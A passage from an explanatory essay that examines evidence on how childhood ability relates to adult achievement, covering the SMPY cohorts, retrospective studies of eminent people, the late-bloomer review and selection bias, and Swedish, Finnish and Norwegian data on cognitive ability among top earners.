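How exceptional the group appears also depends on the comparison. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 members of the third cohort with 586 of the graduate students from 1992, when both groups were in their mid-thirties. The graduate students had already chosen science, won places at leading programmes and started their training. More of them had patents (26.6%, against 14.5% of the cohort). But the two groups were about equally likely to hold a tenured or tenure-track post at a top-50 university, and almost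 everyone earning more than $250,000 was in the cohort. One test before age 13 had identified future professors nearly as well as the admissions committees of the best doctoral programmes.

### From the top 1% to the top 0.01%

The two oldest cohorts, whose members only had to be in the top 1%, have had longer to build their careers. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, surveyed 1,650 of them about four decades after their childhood tests. By then 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organizations. Together the participants had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, and secured 681 patents and $358 million in grants.

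The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was one of the children in the second cohort, wrote in a blog post that some of the paper's other figures surprised him. The researchers classified about 15% of his cohort as chief executives, and he suspected that this included self-employed people who owned businesses. He also doubted that the top 1% of the married men earned only $400,000, given how many doctors and executives there were. Another blogger he cited thought the researchers had collected incomes in broad bands and converted them badly. These doubts do not affect the counts of patents or professors.

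About 23% of people in SMPY's top 1% groups earned doctorates, compared with 44% of those in the top 1 in 10,000. In the top 1% groups, 4.1% had tenure at a research university by about age 50, compared with 7.5% of the more selective group by age 38. As a rough comparison, both rates were about twice as high in the group that was a hundred times rarer. Patents per person were almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42, although the more selective group was over ten years younger and included people chosen for verbal ability.

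Whether this counts as a steep return to intelligence depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or ratios. On a bell curve with an SD of 15, the average IQ is about 140 in the top 1% and 159 in the top 1 in 10,000. The doctorate rate rises from 2% to 23% over the 40 points between the general population and the top 1%, and from 23% to 44% over the next 19. In percentage points, the second step brings the same gain for about half as much IQ. In ratios, the first step multiplies the rate by more than eleven and the second by less than two. The second step in IQ is also imprecise, because SMPY chose its rarest group for one strong ability, not for IQ. The data rule out a flat line above an IQ of 120, but they don't settle which description of the slope to use.

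### Mathematical and verbal minds

The level of a child's scores helps predict how much she will achieve, and the balance between them helps predict her field. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, by Ferriman Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, summarizes the SMPY findings this way. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues had earlier shown the link between balance and field by dividing the third cohort into three groups according to which SAT score was stronger, then comparing the undergraduate degrees that participants had earned or were planning by age 23.

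| Stronger ability at 13 | People | Average mathematics score | Average verbal score | Degree in mathematics, physical science or engineering | Degree in humanities or arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 185 | 729 | 473 | 69% | 8% |
| About equal | 62 | 719 | 632 | 58% | 23% |
| Verbal | 73 | 556 | 660 | 29% | 42% |

Boys made up 91% of the mathematical group and fewer than half of the verbal group, so a difference between the sexes could explain part of the contrast between the groups. The contrast remains within each sex, however. Among the men, 72% of the mathematical group chose mathematics, physical science or engineering, compared with 45% of the verbal group. Among the women, the figures were 44% and 17%.

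Kell and colleagues found that for 94% of the cohort, even the weaker of the two scores was in the top 1%, so a participant who became a novelist could probably have managed a physics degree. Participants seem to have moved towards what they did best, and the pattern was still visible in their jobs and creative work at 38. Makel and colleagues found the same in the Duke group.

Tests of spatial ability, meaning skill at picturing and manipulating shapes, provide information that the SAT does not. In the late 1970s SMPY gave spatial tests to 563 talent-search children in the top 1%. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Researchers sorted these into four categories: patents; biology and medicine; other science and technology; and humanities, arts, law and social science. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the mathematics and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the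 variation in people's categories, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. Patent holders tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while people who published in the humanities tended to be stronger in verbal ability. The result is impressive for tests taken 35 years earlier, but 82% of the variation remains unexplained, so the three scores are not a sound basis for choosing a child's career.

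A search by general IQ alone would treat a future engineer and a future novelist as the same kind of talent.

### How far to trust the figures

Participants reported their own degrees and incomes, and some may have exaggerated. For the third cohort, the researchers looked up jobs, patents and publications online, and probably undercounted them, since a search can miss a patent but is unlikely to turn up one that doesn't exist. Neither error seems large enough to turn a rate of 1% into 9% or 15%.

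Dropout is a bigger worry, because people with disappointing careers may be less willing to answer questions about them. In the third cohort's survey at age 23, 80% of the men and 93% of the women responded, and the later results cover the 320 people who did. If none of the missing members ever earned a doctorate, which is an extreme assumption, the doctorate rate falls from 44% to about 37%. The rate could also be higher, since figures from Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, who counted 380 members of the same cohort, work out at 52%. It is probably best to treat all these percentages as accurate to within several points and ignore the decimals.

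Family advantage is harder to rule out. Children enter a talent search only if a school tests them and a parent agrees, and SMPY has no comparison group of children with ordinary scores from the same kinds of homes. In the third cohort, 30% had at least one parent born abroad, compared with 41% of its most successful members. This suggests that something about these families mattered as well as the scores, perhaps ambition, education or selective immigration. Coaching for the test is a less likely explanation, since Gelman recalls that children in the 1970s took the SAT without practice tests.

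Family background affects the comparison with the general public most, because the public includes many people who grew up with far fewer advantages. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between quarters of the top 1%, since all of those children were found through the same searches. It could still explain part of the difference between quarters if the highest scorers also had the most helpful parents.

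Opportunity affects how many very able people earn doctorates. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared doctorate rates in three studies of people in about the top 1%. The rate for men hardly changed, at 27% in Terman's study, 30% in a sample tested in 1960 and 28% in SMPY's 1970s cohorts. For women it was 4%, 5% and 24%. A change in ability cannot explain such a large increase between 1960 and the 1970s.

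The programme itself may have changed the results. According to a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's post *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the writer Erik Hoel objects that SMPY did more than observe gifted children, since 95% of the third cohort used some form of academic acceleration. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues report that 82% studied a subject ahead of their age group, 57% took college courses while in high school, and 49% skipped at least one grade.

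SMPY's researchers can hardly dismiss this, since they believe acceleration works. Lubinski and Benbow cite two 25-year studies in which gifted children who had accelerated more went on to produce more creative work, such as scientific publications, than equally able children who had accelerated less. But nobody assigned the children to acceleration at random, so the more driven ones may have both sought it out and worked harder later. If acceleration does help, the over-representation ratio of nine reflects an unusual education as well as ability. Hoel's objection applies less to differences within the top 1%, because lower scorers in the same searches could accelerate too, but it still applies somewhat, because the highest scorers probably got the most attention.

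The outcomes also fall well short of historic importance. The most distinguished people in the two top 1-in-10,000 groups have had remarkable careers. They include a lawyer who had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court, a codirector of an organ-transplant centre and the holder of 43 patents. Kell and Lubinski acknowledge that genius in the historical sense is too rare to study in samples like these. A list of the top 20 figures in each of 20 major fields over some 2,800 years has only about 400 names. Samples of 259 and 320 people could easily include no one of that rank, even if extreme ability greatly improved a person's chances.

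Many participants were also still in mid-career when the researchers last counted. The SMPY team's newest papers in Gwern's bibliography date from 2022 and 2023. The next large set of results will cover the 1970s cohorts, now in their sixties. In January, SMPY told them to expect a new survey in January 2027, about 15 years after the last one (*Study Updates*, 2026).

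## Why gifted children and eminent adults are mostly different people

Terman and the SMPY team followed children into adulthood. Retrospective studies start with adults who have already succeeded, and can include people so distinguished that a sample of a few hundred children would hardly ever contain one.

### Cox's geniuses and Roe's scientists

Catharine Cox, who trained under Terman at Stanford, made the most ambitious attempt in *The Early Mental Traits of Three Hundred Geniuses* (1926). She began with the psychologist James McKeen Cattell's list of the thousand most eminent people in history, which he based on how much space each had in biographical dictionaries. She took people born after 1450 from the upper half of the list, left out those famous mainly for their noble birth, and ended with 301, including Newton and Goethe.

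None of the eminent people Cox studied had taken an IQ test. Cox used biographies and letters to collect evidence of each person's early reading, schoolwork and writing, and raters judged the age at which an average child could do the same. Their IQ estimates averaged about 135 for the years up to 17 and about 145 for the years from 17 to 26.

Raters who had little evidence tended to give IQ estimates close to 100. They gave Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son who left school early to work for a bookbinder, about 105 for his childhood and 150 for his early adulthood. The estimate presumably rose because he had begun to leave records. Cox adjusted her averages upwards to correct for this problem, though nobody can know how large the adjustment should be. The estimates may also have been inflated because the raters knew how these lives had turned out and biographers like stories of precocious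 children. Within the group, estimated IQ was only weakly related to eminence, which is unsurprising because everyone in it was already famous.

For *The Making of a Scientist* (1953), the clinical psychologist Anne Roe relied on leading researchers to pick out the most distinguished men in their fields, and persuaded 64 biologists, physicists, psychologists and anthropologists to take part. They were generally in their forties or fifties, according to the pseudonymous writer Gwern in *Genius Revisited Revisited*. Roe interviewed them at length and gave them difficult verbal, spatial and mathematical tests. On an IQ scale, their median scores were about 166 for verbal ability, 154 for mathematical and 137 for spatial, and the lowest verbal score was about 121. The physicists skipped the mathematical test because it was too easy for them.

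Roe warned that she had converted the scores to IQs using assumptions she had not checked, so the medians are safer to read as "very high" than as exact ranks. She also had no comparison group of ordinary scientists with the same training. Her results suggest that eminent scientists usually score far above average, but not that their scores distinguish them from less eminent colleagues.

### Base rates and regression to the mean

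The rarer eminence is, the more the results of Roe's approach and Terman's can differ.

Imagine a million people, of whom 100 become eminent, and suppose that 30 of those 100 come from the 10,000 people in the top 1% of ability. The top 1% then supplies 30 times its share of eminent people, so ability matters a great deal in this example. Yet a researcher who followed the 10,000 gifted people forward would find that 99.7% of them never became eminent, and one who looked back from the 100 eminent people would find that 70 had not been in the top 1%.

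Childhood test scores also predict adult scores imperfectly. The best guess for how far a person's later score will be from the group's average is the earlier score's distance from that average multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. If the average is 100 and the correlation is 0.9, children who score 145 will average 140.5 when retested. If the correlation is 0.5, they will average 122.5. Some children will score above these averages and others below, so the spread of scores in the whole population can stay the same.

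By the same calculation, if the correlation is 0.5, adults who score 145 will have averaged 122.5 as children, so many of them will have seemed merely bright. If scores follow a bell curve with that correlation, only about 13% of the children in the top 1% will still be there as adults. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the figure is only about 54%. Gifted children can become less exceptional even if nothing went wrong in their upbringing, and brilliant adults can have bloomed late for no special reason.

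### The two laureates Terman turned away

Terman tested two future Nobel laureates as boys and rejected both. William Shockley later shared a prize for the invention of the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won one for work in particle physics. Critics have cited them since the early 1990s as proof that Terman's study or his tests failed. Gwern reports that Shockley's recorded scores at eight or nine were about 11 points below the cut-off of 140, or 6 below the 135 that Terman sometimes accepted.

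Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, simulated the search to see how often it would have found either boy. They modelled a pool of 168,000 candidates, allowed for errors in the test scores, and assumed a relation between IQ and winning a Nobel prize. Terman was unlikely to select a future laureate, mostly because few people win the prize and his IQ cut-off was high.

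A rougher calculation gives the same answer. Terman's 1,528 participants were 0.9% of a pool of 168,000. Suppose the children he selected were 30 times as likely as the average candidate to win a Nobel prize. Each of the two future laureates would then have had a 27% chance of being selected, and Terman would have had a 53% chance of missing both. Missing both would have been even more likely in the full pool of a quarter of a million pupils that his search covered.

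Terman could have admitted Shockley by lowering the cut-off to 129, but he would then have had to follow between five and six times as many children for the rest of their lives, assuming a bell curve with an SD of 16. Warne and colleagues conclude that the changes needed to catch one or both laureates were impractical, and that predicting eminence requires measuring other traits as well as cognitive ability. Their simulation had to assume how closely IQ and Nobel prizes are related, so it cannot show how close the relation is. It does show that the rejection of two future laureates is poor evidence that IQ and Nobel prizes are unrelated.

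### Hunter College Elementary School

Hunter College Elementary School in New York has chosen its pupils by IQ since the 1940s, usually when they are four or five. *Genius Revisited* (1993), by Rena Subotnik, Lee Kassan and colleagues, describes a 1988 survey of people who attended between 1948 and 1960. Of about 600 former pupils from those years, 210 replied. Their IQs at entry averaged 157 and ranged from 122 to 196.

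By ordinary standards they had done extremely well. More than 80% held at least a master's degree, and 68% of the men and 40% of the women had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. The men's median income was $75,000 and the women's $40,000. Only two women described themselves mainly as homemakers, a far smaller share than among Terman's women.

But Subotnik and her colleagues had hoped for more. Nobody in the group had transformed a field, and the researchers concluded that there were "no superstars". They wondered whether the school had encouraged competition too little, or whether its pupils had grown up too contented. The book's foreword contrasts the pupils with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had been an unhappy prodigy with a domineering father.

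Gwern argues that the lack of superstars needs no such explanation. He puts the number of American science laureates at about one per million people. Even if every Hunter pupil had a 1 in 600 chance of winning, more than 1,600 times that rate, a group of 600 would still produce no laureate 37% of the time.

Gwern also argues that most of the pupils did not grow up to have IQs near 157. Scores at age five correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6 with adult scores, partly because high scorers at that age include children who develop early as well as those who will end up most able. Using a correlation of 0.5, he estimates that the pupils would have averaged about 133 as adults (roughly 1 person in 70 scores that high) if the population they came from averaged 110, or 128 (1 in 30) if it matched the general average of 100. If the pupils' adult average was 133, only about 32 of the 600 would have remained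 above 157.

These adult IQs are calculated, because *Genius Revisited* reports no adult scores. A larger share of Hunter's men had doctorates or professional degrees than of SMPY's top 1 in 10,000, which would be surprising if the Hunter group's average IQ was about 130. Prosperous or ambitious families might explain this, as might the absence of the 65% who did not answer the survey. Regression almost certainly happened at Hunter, but nobody knows how much.

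Gwern tries to test his argument with Hunter College High School, which chooses most of its pupils by an examination at about age 11, when scores predict adult ability much better than earlier scores do. He finds about 96 of its former pupils on Wikipedia, compared with about five from the elementary school, and estimates that a high-school graduate was about eight times as likely to become notable. But the high school admits about 3.5 times as many pupils from outside as the elementary school does, so his counts give a ratio of between five and six. Many Wikipedia entries also omit a person's elementary school, so the count for that school may be too low. The comparison is consistent with his explanation but is weak evidence for it.

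SMPY tested children at 12 or 13, so their scores should have regressed toward the mean much less than those of children tested younger. That may help explain why its highest scorers still stood out as adults.

### Nineteen datasets on top performers

The same question arises outside school and science, for example with junior athletes and chess prodigies. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reviews much of this evidence, using 19 datasets on 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, classical composers and the world's best chess players. The strongest evidence on early life comes from sport. The largest dataset from outside sport covers runs of success in the adult careers of about 26,000 scientists, film directors and artists, and has no data on childhood.

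The review's best-known claim is that nearly 90% of early and later top performers are different people. In sport, 82% of international juniors never competed internationally as seniors, and 72% of international seniors had not competed internationally as juniors.

Güllich and colleagues combine these two percentages by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. For example, if 18 of 100 international juniors go on to compete as seniors, and those 18 make up 28% of the senior group, then that group has about 64 people. The two groups together contain 146 different people, of whom about 12% appear in both groups and 88% in only one.

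This formula gives a low overlap whenever one group is much larger than the other, no matter how well early success predicts later success. For example, the review compares children in the top 1% for cognitive ability with adults in the top 5% for earnings. Among 10,000 people, that is 100 gifted children and 500 high earners.

| Gifted children who become high earners | Compared with the base rate | Overlap | "Different people" |
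|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | the same | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 20 of 100 | 4 times | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| 50 of 100 | 10 times | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 of 100 | 20 times | 20% | 80% |

Even if every gifted child became a high earner, 80% of the people in the two groups combined would belong to only one of them. If half did, which would be a remarkably high rate, the figure would be more than 90%.

Güllich and colleagues report an overlap of only 1% for this comparison, which would mean that about 6 of the 100 gifted children became high earners, hardly more than the 5 expected by chance. But for the share of high earners who were gifted as children, the review cites US census tables of income. These tables contain no childhood test scores, so that share cannot come from tracing individual people. The 99% figure for non-overlap therefore deserves very little weight.

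Two groups of equal size could overlap completely, but regression to the mean reduces the overlap. By this formula, the top 1% on two measures would be about 93% different people if the measures correlate at 0.5, and about 77% different if they correlate at 0.8. A figure near 90% is therefore compatible with a fairly strong positive relation between early and later performance.

International junior athletes are much more likely than other athletes to reach international senior championships. From seven samples covering 1.8 million people, the review gives an odds ratio of 49. If 18% of the juniors succeeded, as in the larger set of studies, this ratio implies a success rate of about 0.4% among all other athletes, and the juniors' rate would be about 41 times as high. Still, most international seniors come from the other athletes because there are so many more of them.

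### Slow starters at the very top

Güllich and colleagues claim that among the very best adults, those who rise highest tend to have performed worse when young. They compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. Early in the 28 years before the prize or nomination, the future laureates' work ranked lower for citations than the nominees' work. Compared with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award, 45 German Nobel laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to become full professors.

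Citations may not give a fair comparison, though. The Nobel committees keep nominations secret for 50 years, so the unsuccessful nominees probably come mostly from the first half of the twentieth century, while the laureates seem to include winners up to 2007. Science grew a great deal over that time, and a young researcher in a larger field has more people to outrank.

The evidence from chess is much thinner, with only 15 players in one group and nine in the other, so one or two unusual careers could change the result. Players who had been in the world's top three were rated on average 62 points lower at age 14 than those who had ranked fourth to tenth, but 48 points higher at their peak. A player with a 62-point advantage on chess's Elo rating scale can expect to take about 59% of the points in games against the weaker player. The review also gives Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion,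 as an example of someone who seemed less remarkable early on. A reader commenting on The Common Reader, a literary blog, objects that Anand was in the Indian national team at 15 and became the country's adult champion at 16.

In sport, the researchers could also compare training. The most successful juniors had started early, specialized in one sport and practised it more than their rivals. But world-class adults had started their main sport later, practised it less and spent more time on other sports than athletes who had reached only national level. On average, the world-class athletes had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence.

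Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Children who try several activities may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. Varied practice may make them better learners later. They may also be less likely to get injured, burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy. All three explanations are reasonable, but they depend on the claim that an early start and heavy practice hold people back from the very highest level, and other researchers soon questioned that claim.

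### How selection can reverse a relation

Elite volleyball players who are short tend to be excellent jumpers. Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* explains that height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but someone who has neither is unlikely to play at a high level. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. A "collider" is a result that two or more causes influence. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether Güllich and colleagues had made this mistake, and pointed out that short players seem to do well in today's professional basketball.

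The paradox can turn a positive relationship into a negative one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young athletes, 100 are already junior stars. Some of the 1,000 become world-class as adults, some reach national level, and the rest leave the sport.

| Adult outcome | Junior stars | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| World class | 20 | 45 |
| National level | 60 | 55 |
| Left the sport | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

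Twenty per cent of the junior stars become world class, compared with 5% of the others, so a junior star is four times as likely to reach that level. But a researcher who studied only the 180 adults still competing would find that 25% of the former junior stars were world class, compared with 45% of the others. Early success would appear to be a handicap, since 31% of the world-class athletes had been junior stars, compared with 52% of those at national level.

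The reversal happens because early stars in this example are much less likely to leave. Coaches might keep them because of their reputation, while an unknown athlete has to be outstanding to stay. The data on the 180 athletes are accurate, but they would be a very poor basis for advising parents.

The epidemiologist Michel Nivard makes this argument against the *Science* review, writing that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection" (quoted in *Selektions bias*, on the Danish blog Punditokraterne). The computer scientist Alex Dimakis, in a post quoted on bubbles.town, argues that the review is an example of both Berkson's paradox and the base-rate fallacy, since elite young performers are about 40 times as likely as the general population to reach the adult elite.

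The second accusation is too harsh if it means that Güllich and colleagues overlooked base rates. They report the odds ratio of 49 and explain that most adult champions are non-stars because there are so many more non-stars. But their summary leads with the 90% figure, which is easy to misread. The headline of Semafor's report on the study, *Late bloomers tend to outperform child prodigies, study says* (2026), suggests that a slow start is generally an advantage, though the article adds that being a clever child probably still points to success as an adult.

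Nivard's criticism is more serious, though it depends on how people entered the samples. If researchers take everyone above some level of adult performance and look back, an overall positive relation between early and adult performance will usually weaken but will not turn negative. It can turn negative only if early success also affects who gets into the sample, separately from how good they eventually become. A reader commenting on The Common Reader makes the same distinction, and notes that studies avoid the problem if they follow young stars forward or select people only by adult performance.

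Some of the review's comparisons start from adult performance, but early success could still have affected who was included. A junior champion may find it easier to get funding and keep a place in a national squad. A scientist famous at 30 may attract nominations for work that was never quite good enough for a prize. Nobody has shown how much this happened in the review's samples.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint on selection bias in research on expertise, comes closest to a test. Using simulations and records that followed chess players and athletes over time, the researchers found that selection alone can make an early advantage look weaker or even look like a disadvantage. The result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly one defines "elite". The researchers object to treating the patterns among top adults as evidence of how excellence develops,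 though they do not dispute that the patterns exist.

Güllich and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their review already addresses part of the criticism. They consider whether range restriction or regression to the mean could explain their results, and answer that neither would produce a negative relation or make the predictors change direction. Range restriction was already a familiar concern, and *Right-Tail Range Restriction* calls it a "lurking threat" to research on experts. Güllich and colleagues are largely right, because range restriction by itself weakens a correlation without reversing it. But their review does not discuss Berkson's paradox, which can reverse a correlation.

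### What is left of the late-bloomer claim

Most top young performers do not reach the same rank as adults, and most top adult performers were not top performers when young. Base rates and regression to the mean make both facts likely in any field where early performance predicts adult performance imperfectly, so neither fact shows that prodigies develop differently from other people.

There is fairly good evidence in sport, but weak evidence in chess and science, that the very best adults were often behind their closest rivals when young. Part of this pattern may be real, because boys who go through puberty early win junior competitions and lose their advantage when the others catch up. That would make early results a misleading measure of talent, but it would not show that early success did any harm.

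The evidence does not fully support the practical advice. Güllich and colleagues write that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for elite programmes. By their figures, a coach who picked 100 international juniors could expect about 18 to become international seniors, while one who picked 100 other athletes at random could expect fewer than one. A programme that admits only early stars will miss most future champions, so it makes sense to leave room for late entrants, but ignoring early results would be worse than relying on them alone. Practising several disciplines may also be good advice, but testing it would require a study that followed specialists and generalists from childhood, including those who gave up.

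The dispute is less about intelligence than its prominence suggests. In the review, early performance mostly means results in the same field, such as junior medals or a chess rating at 14, and a child with a very high IQ may have no such results. The review's only comparison that starts from childhood cognitive ability is the one with high earners, which uses the unreliable figure of 99%. SMPY's comparison of quarters within the top 1% is much better evidence of how childhood cognitive ability relates to adult achievement.

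## How able top earners, executives and political leaders are

Hardly any of the gifted children in these studies became very rich or powerful, so the studies reveal little about how able the rich and powerful are. Sweden, Finland and Norway have much better records. For decades their armed forces tested the cognitive ability of most young men, and researchers can link the scores to tax records and company registers. Unlike Anne Roe, who tested eminent scientists in middle age, the Nordic researchers have scores from before the men's careers began, including scores for men who were unsuccessful. The main weakness of the records is that they leave out women, whom the armed forces did not conscript.

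### A plateau in Sweden

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, asked whether the best-paid and most prestigious jobs go to highly intelligent men. According to Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog that quotes the paper at length, the sample was 59,387 Swedish-born men. All had taken the army's test at 18 or 19, and the researchers averaged their pay over the eleven years centred on age 40. The test is scored in "stanines", which run from 1 to 9, with 5 in the middle and each step equal to half an SD. The scale is designed so that only about the top 4% of people get a 9.

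Over most of the pay range, men who earned more had scored higher on the ability test. Above about €60,000 a year, scores levelled off at roughly one SD above average, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned about twice as much as men in the second and third per cent from the top, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

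Keuschnigg and his colleagues had predicted something like this. They drew on a model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In the model, an early success makes later successes more likely. Extremely able people do well, but there are few of them, and moderately able people who had an early lucky break outnumber them at the very top. Keuschnigg's team adds rich or well-connected parents as a second source of undeserved advantage. But their data on pay and test scores show only the shape of the curve, and other causes could produce the same shape.

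Swedish men earning €60,000 are on average well above the middle of the population in ability. If the plateau is real, one cannot infer that men earning €120,000 are abler still. In its announcement, Linköping University says the study suggests that "one cannot infer high intelligence from high income", which is too strong if it means that income is uninformative.

### How high the average should be

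A moderate correlation between ability and earnings is enough to produce the plateau's modest level, which many readers took as the surprising part of the finding.

If ability and earnings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4, we can estimate the average ability of top earners from their earnings. The top 1% average 2.67 SDs above the mean in earnings, so their expected ability is 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 SDs above the mean, or an IQ of about 116. The top 10% average 1.75 SDs above the mean in earnings, so their expected ability is 0.70 SDs above the mean, or an IQ of 110 or 111. This is regression to the mean again, with earnings in place of an earlier test score. The top 1% should therefore have an average IQ near 115 even if every extra point of ability keeps raising a man's pay.

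A correlation of 0.4 between ability and earnings is plausible for Sweden, but the figure depends on how earnings are measured. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) used the same army tests for more than a million men. Ability and year of birth together accounted for 18% of the variation in monthly wages (on a logarithmic scale) but only 5% of the variation in annual earnings, which also depend on how much of the year a man worked. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.43 and 0.22. At a correlation of 0.22, the top 1% of earners would average only about 0.6 SDs above the mean in ability.

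The flatness of the Swedish curve is harder to explain away. If ability and earnings correlated at 0.4, average ability would be 0.51 SDs above the mean for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, 0.83 for those between the 97th and 99th percentiles, and 1.07 for the top 1%. In Sweden it did not rise at all over roughly that range. Chance is unlikely to be the reason, because the top 1% of the sample, about 590 men, is large enough to fix their average score to within about 0.08 SDs, and the expected rise between the last two groups alone is 0.24.

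The height of the plateau is also a little uncertain, because the men in the sample had an average stanine of 5.45, while the middle of the scale is 5. A score of 7 is one SD above the middle but only 0.78 SDs above the average man in the study. If Keuschnigg and colleagues measured from the middle, the top 1% scored somewhat below the 1.07 in the example, while the top 10% as a whole scored about as high as expected.

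### No plateau in Finland and Norway

The economists Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö did not find the same plateau among more than 350,000 men in each of the two neighbouring countries. According to the abstract of their paper, *Steeper at the Top*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1% of earners scored on average one SD higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half an SD higher than the bottom 1%. Scores rose most steeply with earnings at the top, where the Swedish curve was flat or falling.

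*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier draft on Finland alone, details the comparison with Sweden.

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a score and eleven years of earnings | 59,387 | 336,000 |
| Which men | Started full employment between 1991 and 2003 | Born between 1962 and 1974 |
| Share of men tested | 94% on average | 80% |
| Test | Four parts | Three parts |
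| Score | Nine-point scale | Nine-point scale, and a finer score from the separate parts |
| Earnings | Wages | Wages and business income |
| Ages at which earnings count | 35 to 45 | 35 to 45 |
| Ability among the top 10% of earners | Flat, then slightly lower | Rises ever more steeply |

Below the top tenth of earners, the relationship between ability and earnings looks almost the same in Finland and Sweden. Average ability is close to the middle of the scale for the lower half of earners and starts to rise at around the 40th percentile. In Finland it keeps rising above the 90th percentile. The share of men with the highest score on the nine-point scale reaches 29% in Finland's top 1% of earners, whereas in Sweden that share falls sharply above the 97th percentile.

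The title of the Marginal Revolution post overstates these results. A plot of ability against earnings rank looks steepest at the top even when the relation is perfectly steady, because people at the top of a bell curve are further apart. With a correlation of 0.4, moving from the 50th percentile of earnings to the 51st adds about 0.01 SDs of ability, while moving from the second-highest percentile to the highest adds about 0.2. The same correlation predicts that men at the 80th percentile of earnings will be, on average, at the 60th percentile of ability, men at the 90th at the 65th, and the top 1% at the 78th. Terviö's figures are 60, 68 and 80. The upper half of the Finnish curve is therefore close to what an ordinary correlation would produce even if ability mattered no more at the top than elsewhere.

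In the Finnish data, top earners differ less from one another in ability than other men do. The middle half of scores spans about 1.5 SDs among men in the lower half of earnings, but only 0.9 SDs among those in the top 1%. Bratsberg and colleagues found almost no top earners with the lowest scores, so high pay seems to require a certain minimum of ability. Ability does not guarantee high pay, however, since some high-scoring men earned very little.

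### Attempts to explain the difference

Terviö called the difference between the countries a mystery, and nobody seems to have solved it since. He considered several explanations but found none convincing. The tests have a different number of parts and the birth years only partly overlap, but it is hard to see why that would matter only for the top tenth of earners. Perhaps more of Sweden's future top earners were bored by the test, which would have made their scores less accurate. Swedish men took the test before military service, while Finnish men took it in their first weeks of service. The two economies might also reward ability differently, although he could not think why they would.

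The definition of income is a more promising explanation, though the Finnish evidence counts against it. *The Ability Gradient in Tax responsiveness* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2022) found that Swedes in the top tenth of ability reacted twice as strongly as the average person to a point where the tax rate jumps, partly because able business owners shifted income to avoid it. An owner who pays himself in dividends drops down a ranking based on wages, so the highest wage groups lose some of their ablest members. But Terviö notes that Finland's tax system encourages the same shifting, and his results hardly changed when he left business income out. The Finnish curve was also steep despite a defect in the official wage data that should have made a plateau more likely. Each year the statistics office had replaced every wage in the top 1% with the median for that group.

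The Swedish sample is unusual in who it includes. Keuschnigg and colleagues began with 670,203 men who entered full employment between 1991 and 2003 and kept the 9% who had a usable test score and a complete record of earnings. The starting dates are more troubling than the requirement for complete records, since Terviö imposed the same requirement in Finland and got the same shape. A man born in 1962 could qualify only if he started full-time work at about 29 or later, which leaves out most men of his age who went straight from school or university into a job. Nobody has shown that restricting the starting dates flattens the curve, but the Finnish study didn't do so, and repeating the Swedish analysis without the restriction would be an obvious check.

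Both studies used earnings at ages 35 to 45 for the main result, so differences in career stage cannot explain it, contrary to a suggestion in Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income*. The post usefully points out, however, that in the Swedish researchers' plot of men's earnings 20 years into their careers, average ability still seemed to rise slightly among the highest earners, and that the curve for year ten was the flattest. These are readings from a graph, but they suggest that the plateau may be less sharp than the headline result suggests.

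Some very well-paid industries may also pay more than the ability of their staff would predict. Finance is the best-documented case. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, report that Swedish finance workers earned 110% of the average private-sector wage in the mid-1980s and 170% in 2014. In the period the researchers could study, which began in 1990, the workers' test scores did not improve, either on average or among the best paid. Law, consulting, accounting and information technology had abler staff and paid less. The top earners therefore include men in finance who are able, but no abler than lawyers or programmers earning half as much. High pay in finance could explain the difference between the countries only if finance made up a larger share of top earners in Sweden than in Finland and Norway.

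The studies tested different men in different countries, so neither result refutes the other. The evidence favours the Finnish and Norwegian results, which come from larger samples with simpler selection and agree with each other. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have also released a replication package in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*. The Swedish plateau is probably best treated as a local finding until someone reproduces it elsewhere. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where one of the Swedish study's researchers works, cautions that the result covers only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills.

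### How much the ablest men earn

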